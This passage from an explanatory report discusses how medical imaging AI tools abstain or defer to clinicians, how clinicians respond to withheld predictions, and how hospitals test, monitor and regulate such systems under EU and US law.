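### One structure or the whole result

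When one of ten outlined structures fails a check, a segmentation program can withhold that structure or all ten. If the check wrongly flags 2% of correct masks for each structure, and the false alarms are independent, withholding only the flagged structures loses 2% of the correct masks. Withholding all ten would lose every result for 18% of the patients whose masks are all correct.

Zenk and colleagues judged whole images in their comparison of confidence scores, reasoning that the next step usually needs a decision about the whole result. Whether a system should withhold the whole result or only part of it depends on what that step is. If the left kidney's mask touches the last slice, the kidney tool should withhold the left volume and the total, but it can still report the right volume. A radiotherapy plan needs an outline of every organ it has to spare, so if one is missing, the plan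 has to wait until somebody draws it.

How much the program should withhold also depends on why a check failed. A stray region near one kidney gives little reason to doubt the volume of the other, but a flipped image makes both volumes suspect. If several unrelated structures fail at once, the scan is most likely unsuitable, and the program should withhold all results.

### Studies of deferral to clinicians

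Deferral means giving a clinician the cases that the system doesn't answer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a program that decides which cases to defer. It needs only the diagnostic AI's confidence score, so a hospital can add it to a product without access to the model inside.

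CoDoC learns from past cases for which the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the right answer are known. For each score, it estimates how often the AI and the clinician were right, and it defers to the clinician wherever the clinician did better. If the AI is right in 60% of cases with scores around 0.5 and clinicians in 80%, those cases go to the clinicians. A setting determines how much a missed disease counts compared with a false alarm. Because past cases include few cancers, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that a handful of patients doesn't determine which scores lead to deferral.

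Three other projects divided mammograms between AI and radiologists in different ways:

- A 2025 study led by Verboom, which RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* describes, let the AI decide alone when it was certain. Two radiologists read the other examinations.
- Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed ordinary screening at 12 German sites. The AI tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal, warned radiologists who were about to pass a highly suspicious one, and gave no opinion on the rest.
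- Kelly and colleagues simulated the AI as the second of two readers. Women whose images it could not process kept two human readers.

| Study | Share handled by AI | Human work | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvijotham and colleagues, simulation with 25,856 British women | About two thirds | 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1 | 68.3% found, 67.6% with two readers |
| RSNA, simulation with 41,469 examinations | 38% | 38% less | 6.6 found per 1,000, similar to two readers |
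| Eisemann and colleagues, real screening of 461,818 women | 56.7% tagged normal, but radiologists read them all | 43% less time on tagged examinations | 45 found among 262,055 tagged as normal |
| Kelly and colleagues, simulation with 115,973 women | Second reading for about 93% | 46% fewer readings, 60% more arbitration | 231 found that two readers missed, 40 missed that they found |

The German study is the strongest evidence because it took place in daily practice. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, after adjustment for differences between the groups, and they recalled women at about the same rate. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may still have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

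The 45 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal include only those that radiologists found despite the tag. They found 1.3 per 10,000 tagged examinations when at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer, and 2.3 when neither did. The numbers are small, and the choice of viewer may explain the gap, but the gap is also consistent with the word "normal" making readers less careful. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for untagged ones. The researchers estimate that the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody had read the tagged examinations.

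In Verboom's study, the AI performed better when it was certain, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 when it was uncertain, according to MedImaging's *AI hybrid strategy improves mammogram interpretation*.

Deferral can't help if the clinician is no better than the AI on the doubtful cases. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of them. For the two best products, CoDoC barely improved on the AI alone, even when the researchers trained it on the test cases themselves.

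Fewer readings do not always mean less work. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, disagreements between the AI and the first reader raised arbitration readings from 7,740 to 12,408, although total reading time still fell by 32%. Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn in their systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, that replacing the second reader may simply move the work to arbitration, while sorting cases by risk consistently halves the work.

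Some studies leave out the cases that deferral is meant for. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* excluded ambiguous cases and those with conflicting readings, so its results can't show how the system would perform on them.

### How people respond to "no answer"

The simulations use decisions that clinicians made without AI and assume that clinicians would decide the same way after the AI abstained. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 hospital clinicians.

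Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, each including a chest X-ray, and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The AI gave a separate prediction for each disease. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong ones, along with a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the diseases whose AI predictions were candidates for hiding.

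| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message expressed no opinion, yet many may have taken it to mean that the disease was absent. Or the diseases with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily. The share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool, and two points higher among those who had. However, the second group also included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups properly.

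These were written cases in an online survey, and the clinicians may be more careful with real patients. But the result raises a serious concern about any program that withholds one structure and reports the others. A clinician could take a blank line for the left kidney to mean that the kidney has no problems. "Left kidney not measured, please check the scan" is safer wording, though the experiment did not test it.

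Abstention can also change how people treat the answers they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on personal finance in which some participants received advice on every decision and others only on some. The advice was always sound, and the program abstained at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the program sometimes abstained, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. Other participants tended to accept less.

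If the same holds in hospitals, abstention would make senior radiologists more willing to use a good tool and junior doctors less willing. But the evidence comes from household budgeting, which is very different from reading X-rays, and greater acceptance helps only if the answers the system does give are right.

### Patients whose cases are rejected more often

A single abstention threshold can produce very different rejection rates in different groups of patients. Suppose a clinic scans 9,000 people with ordinary kidneys and 1,000 with large cysts, and its tool gives a result for 96% of the first group and 60% of the second. Overall coverage is 92.4%, even though the tool abstains on four in ten patients with cysts. In practice, BoneXpert has a high rejection rate for children with achondroplasia.

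A system can abstain more often for one group without being unfair to it. CoDoC deferred to clinicians more often for women over 70, although it wasn't given their ages. The diagnostic AI raised significantly more false alarms than the human reader for these women, and deferral recovered much of the lost accuracy. Requiring the system to answer equally often for every group would have given them more wrong answers.

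When the system abstains and a person reviews the case, the patient may wait longer, while the time the system saves benefits other people. If the same group of patients always waits longest, the hospital should reserve reviewing time for their cases, and the developer should collect more training images from such patients.

Patients in a group whose scans are rarely rejected can be worse off than other patients. If a network makes wrong predictions with high confidence on scans of young children, it will rarely abstain on them, and its high coverage will look like good performance. A hospital therefore has to measure selective risk as well as coverage in each group.

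This may be impossible for small groups. Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences in accuracy by age, ethnicity, breast density or local deprivation, but the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity included too few cancers for a firm conclusion. By the calculation above, even a tool that made no mistakes would have to answer 299 cases from a group before anyone could be 95% sure that its error rate for that group is below 1%. Many hospitals will not see 299 children with a rare bone disease in a decade, so it is safer for them to send every such case to a specialist.

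## Testing the safeguards and monitoring them in use

Testing a network and its checks separately does not show how well they work together. If two checks each catch 80% of wrong outputs, the pair may catch 96% if their misses are independent, or only 80% if both miss the same ones. A hospital therefore has to test the header filter, network, checks and fallback as one system and record what the doctor would see.

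Testers should count silent failures and false alarms separately, because a system that withholds every output has no silent failures but raises a false alarm on every correct output. If a fallback replaces an output, testers should score the replacement.

### What to put in the test

A test of the imaginary kidney tool could use these groups of scans:

| Test scans | Right response |
|---|---|
| Every abdominal CT from an ordinary month, including poor ones | The right volumes, or a refusal where the scan is unusable |
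| Hospitals and scanners that supplied no training scans | The right volumes |
| Heads, knees and chests | Refusal |
| Patients with one kidney removed | One volume, and a note that the other kidney is absent |
| Good scans with added blur, noise or cropping | The right volumes, or a refusal |
| Healthy people with fused or unusually placed kidneys | The right volumes |

The second group of scans has to come from hospitals that supplied none of the training scans. If developers split all their scans at random, the training and test scans come from the same scanners, and few of the test scans are unfamiliar to the network. Zenk describes a brain-tumour network that worked well on adults, mostly from North America and Europe, but failed on scans from an African clinic, a child and a patient with metastases (tumours that had spread from elsewhere in the body). He chose obvious errors as illustrations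 and notes that milder ones are more common.

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing scans, but developers can send the software to the hospitals instead. A 2022 competition that Zenk analysed used this approach to test software on scans from 32 institutions.

Testers can add known amounts of damage to good scans to find the level at which the safeguards start to work. The correct volume is already known, so any error comes from the damage or the network. The table gives invented results for blur.

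| Blur | Typical error in volume | Share of scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% |
| Mild | 6% | 5% |
| Moderate | 14% | 22% |
| Severe | 35% | 97% |

Moderate blur is the most dangerous condition tested, because 78% of moderately blurred scans pass the check with an error large enough to matter. A test with only severe blur would have made the check look excellent. Artificial damage is still a poor substitute for real scans, because a new scanner can change an image in ways nobody thought to imitate.

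### Ranking cases within each site

Pooling scans from several hospitals can make a useless failure detector look good. Suppose a network fails on 5 of 100 scans at one site and 60 of 100 at another. A detector that distinguishes only between sites gives every scan from the second site the same high suspicion score and every scan from the first the same low one. Over all 200 scans its AUROC is 0.81, counting ties as half. Within each site the AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are equal, so the detector would flag either every scan at that site or none.

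The remedy is to rank the scans at each site separately and average the results. Joham and colleagues gave each site equal weight, because one site supplied 270 of their 320 hippocampus scans and would have dominated a pooled ranking. One score based on the whole prostate image looked better in the pooled ranking (5.5) than within sites (7.5, where lower is better).

When sites are weighted equally, a site with 12 scans counts as much as one with 270, so developers should also publish the result for each site. Joham and colleagues recommend reporting the pooled figure too. The pooled figure is useful to anyone who divides reviewers among several hospitals, because part of that job is sending them to the hospital with the most failures.

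### How many cases are enough

Finding no silent failures in a test doesn't mean that the rate is zero. The calculation used earlier for guaranteed thresholds gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence:

| Silent failures found | In 100 cases | In 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% |

If a test finds no failures in n cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. This limit applies separately to each kind of unfamiliar input. If the 300 cases consist of 30 each of ten kinds, finding no failures still allows a failure rate of up to 9.5% for any one kind. The smallest prostate sites in the study by Joham and colleagues had 12 patients, and no failures among 12 would allow a rate of up to 22%.

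Measuring how many errors a check catches takes more scans, because only the scans that the network gets wrong can be used. A check must catch 29 out of 29 errors before we can conclude that it misses fewer than 10% of them. If the network fails on 2% of scans, finding 29 errors takes about 1,450 scans.

Scans from one hospital also reveal little about how a network will perform at another. To estimate what share of new hospitals will have serious trouble, a developer has to count hospitals, not scans. If five hospitals have no serious trouble, the share across all hospitals could still plausibly be as high as 45%, even if each of the five supplied thousands of scans.

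### Why the test cases must stay unseen

Suppose a developer tries 20 rules on a test set with ten wrong outputs, and each rule really catches half of all errors. If the rules' results are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one catches eight or more of the ten. If the developer keeps that rule, they will report a sensitivity of 80% or higher, but on new cases it will catch only half of the errors on average.

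Small adjustments to a limit also make the test set part of the tuning data. This happens, for example, if a developer lowers the minimum kidney volume from 20 ml to 18 ml because the check rejected a correct test mask of 19 ml.

Joham and colleagues avoided this problem with their shape score by choosing its features using only data from the training site. But their foundation-model score was the best of 12 combinations of model and method on the test sites, so its published result probably overstates its performance slightly.

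It is safest for developers to use one set of cases to write rules, another to set thresholds and a third for a single final test. If they change a rule because of a failure in the final test, they can rerun the old cases to check the repair, but they need new cases to estimate the failure rate fairly.

### Reviewing outputs that passed

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the monitoring of radiology AI as often manual, reactive, ad hoc and reliant on user feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. User feedback and incident reports rarely reveal silent failures.

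Somebody has to review a random sample of the outputs that passed every check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests such reviews for X-rays that an AI would report as normal without a radiologist. The reviewer should judge the image before seeing the program's answer, because people reading images tend to accept wrong suggestions.

The clinic in the last section had 40 silent failures among 9,350 answered cases, or 0.43%. If it reviews 100 accepted cases a month, the sample will contain no failure in about two months out of three. But if the rate rises to 3%, one month's sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

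Reviewers can check extra cases from a new scanner, as long as they weight the results by the number of scans from each scanner. Suppose they check 50 of 5,000 scans from the old scanner and find one failure, then check 50 of 100 from the new one and find five. The estimated totals are 100 failures on the old scanner and 10 on the new one, so the overall rate is 110 / 5,100, or 2.2%. Without weighting, the six failures in 100 checked scans would give a rate of 6%.

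### Tracking rejections and missing results

Rejection rates take almost no work to track. If a system normally rejects a share p of its cases, a common pair of alarm limits for a week with n cases is

p ± 3 × √(p (1 − p) / n)

The clinic's check flags 6.5% of cases. In a week with 200 scans, the limits are 1.3% and 11.7%, so staff should investigate if the check flags fewer than 3 scans or more than 23. A sudden fall matters as much as a rise, because the check may have stopped running. Separate charts for each rule help staff find the cause. If many more kidneys touch the last slice, for example, radiographers may be using a new protocol.

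Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe such monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The clinic uses 17 imaging programs of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. For four of the programs, radiologists can mark each result as accepted, rejected or in need of correction, and these marks form a running record of errors.

Weekly counts showed that two programs had stopped running. One, which traces nerve pathways on MRI, stopped because somebody had changed the description attached to the images, so the routing software no longer recognised them. Before the hospital began formal monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

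Another program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing on scans from new photon-counting CT scanners. Each case looked different to the staff who reported it. No one saw the pattern until a yearly review traced the crashes to large images and thin slices rather than to the scanners themselves. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of 2024, but the running average had stayed below 5%. The team then blocked images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm and developed a new model for them.

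These examples mostly concern missing results, which somebody eventually notices, so they are weaker evidence that monitoring finds believable wrong answers. One of the Mayo Clinic's alerts would help with such answers too, because it reports any scanner model that is new to the program.

### A test for drift, and what accuracy missed

Data drift is a change over time in the images a system receives. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a program could detect drift without being given the correct findings for each image. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group from 2016 to 2020, and a network that checks each image for 14 findings.

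An autoencoder reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers, and the researchers added the network's 14 outputs. They then compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later one, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are X-rays from the earlier period, y and y′ are from the later one, and k measures how similar two X-rays are. If nothing has changed, X-rays from different periods are as similar as those from the same period, and the result is close to zero. To find out whether a larger value could be due to chance, the program shuffles the X-rays between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the original ones.

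When Covid-19 arrived, the network's average AUROC hardly changed, but the drift test detected the shift after a delay. The 14 findings came from a labelling scheme that predated the pandemic and did not include Covid-19. If a network still recognises the old findings, its average AUROC will not show that it has no category for a new disease.

The stable AUROC may also mean that the network performed well on the new patients. An alarm is therefore a reason to review more cases rather than to switch the system off. The AUROC itself was not entirely reliable, because a program had extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and drift could have affected that program too.

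Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by replacing part of the later group. To detect drift, they had to replace 5% of the group with patients aged 18 to 35, which raised the share of such patients from about 6% to 11%. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%, which raised the share from about 62% to 73%. They could not explain this difference in sensitivity. When they added more patients from one hospital, average accuracy scores changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more but were noisy.

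The test also needs many images. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, it detected a change when X-rays of men replaced 40% of the images, which would raise men's share from 50% to 70%. With 500, it missed even larger changes. The Mayo Clinic's body composition program runs about 8,158 times a week, so it would collect 4,000 cases in half a week. Its program for kidney and liver volumes runs 16 times a week and would need almost five years. A small hospital is better off with header alerts and case reviews.

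*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* tested sudden changes of manufacturer, patient age and hospital department. Accuracy fell in every case, and the drift test responded most strongly to a new manufacturer. The study is weak evidence about scanner changes, because it included only X-rays from the ten most used devices.

Repeated testing also causes false alarms. A hospital that runs the test every week and reacts whenever the p-value falls below 0.05 should expect two or three alarms a year even if nothing changes.

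Drift can also make the sample used for case reviews unrepresentative. Suppose a program is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and reviewers check 90 men and 10 women each month because patients once came in that ratio. They will measure an error rate of about 9%. If the ratio reverses, the true rate rises to almost 19%, but the reviewers will still measure 9% until they change their sample.

### After a scanner or software change

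The first hazard in the kidney tool's table was a new reconstruction method, and a direct comparison can detect its effect. Radiographers can reconstruct the same CT measurements with the old and new methods, so any difference in volume comes from the software. Suppose the new volumes are 4% larger on average in 30 patients, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The average shift is then between about 3% and 5%, which is easy to detect.

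A hospital usually can't compare a network's outputs on old and new scanners for the same patients, because few patients will have both scans. It should treat images from the new scanner as unfamiliar and have a person check every output at first. After 100 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3%, so the number of cases checked should depend on how much harm an error would do. The hospital should also check the safeguards' thresholds on the new images.

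If the manufacturer changes the network, the hospital can run its old test scans through both versions. It should list the scans that only the old version got right, because the average score may be unchanged even if the new version fails on different patients.

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends making someone responsible for monitoring and agreeing on "stop rules" in advance. For example, the clinic could suspend its system if a monthly sample of 100 contains three or more silent failures. At the system's usual silent failure rate of 0.43%, this would happen by chance in about one month in 100.

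### What the law requires

In the European Union, imaging AI must already meet the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Manufacturers must show that their software performs reliably for its intended use, collect data on it after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds more specific duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI for medical imaging.

| Subject | Duty under the AI Act |
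|---|---|
| Robustness (Article 15) | The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted means. |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. |
| Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72) | The hospital must monitor the system in use, and the manufacturer must collect and analyse data on its performance. |

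These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July but left Articles 14, 15 and 26 unchanged. Under it, manufacturers show compliance as part of the assessment that device law already requires.

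None of these articles requires abstention or plausibility checks. Both would be sensible ways to meet Article 15, but a manufacturer could try to meet it in other ways. Technical standards may become more specific, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

The EU may also reduce these duties before they take effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it may then limit Articles 9 to 15, among others. A separate Commission proposal goes further and would exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission expressly applied them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament's health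 committee voted on the reform of device law on 3 December 2026, but the reform is not yet law. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

In the United States, imaging AI falls under the general law on medical devices. In 2025, most such products needed FDA clearance before sale, and manufacturers had to investigate complaints and report serious incidents. For several kinds of radiology software, including programs that put urgent scans first, manufacturers also had to describe in the labelling situations in which the product might fail, such as poor image quality. The software itself did not have to recognise these situations. Manufacturers could also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a network, instead of seeking a new clearance for each one.

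The FDA's principles of good machine learning practice call for monitoring after launch, and Cook and colleagues cite them as a reason for keeping a person involved. The principles are not binding, and neither they nor the 2025 rules made abstention or plausibility checks a general requirement.
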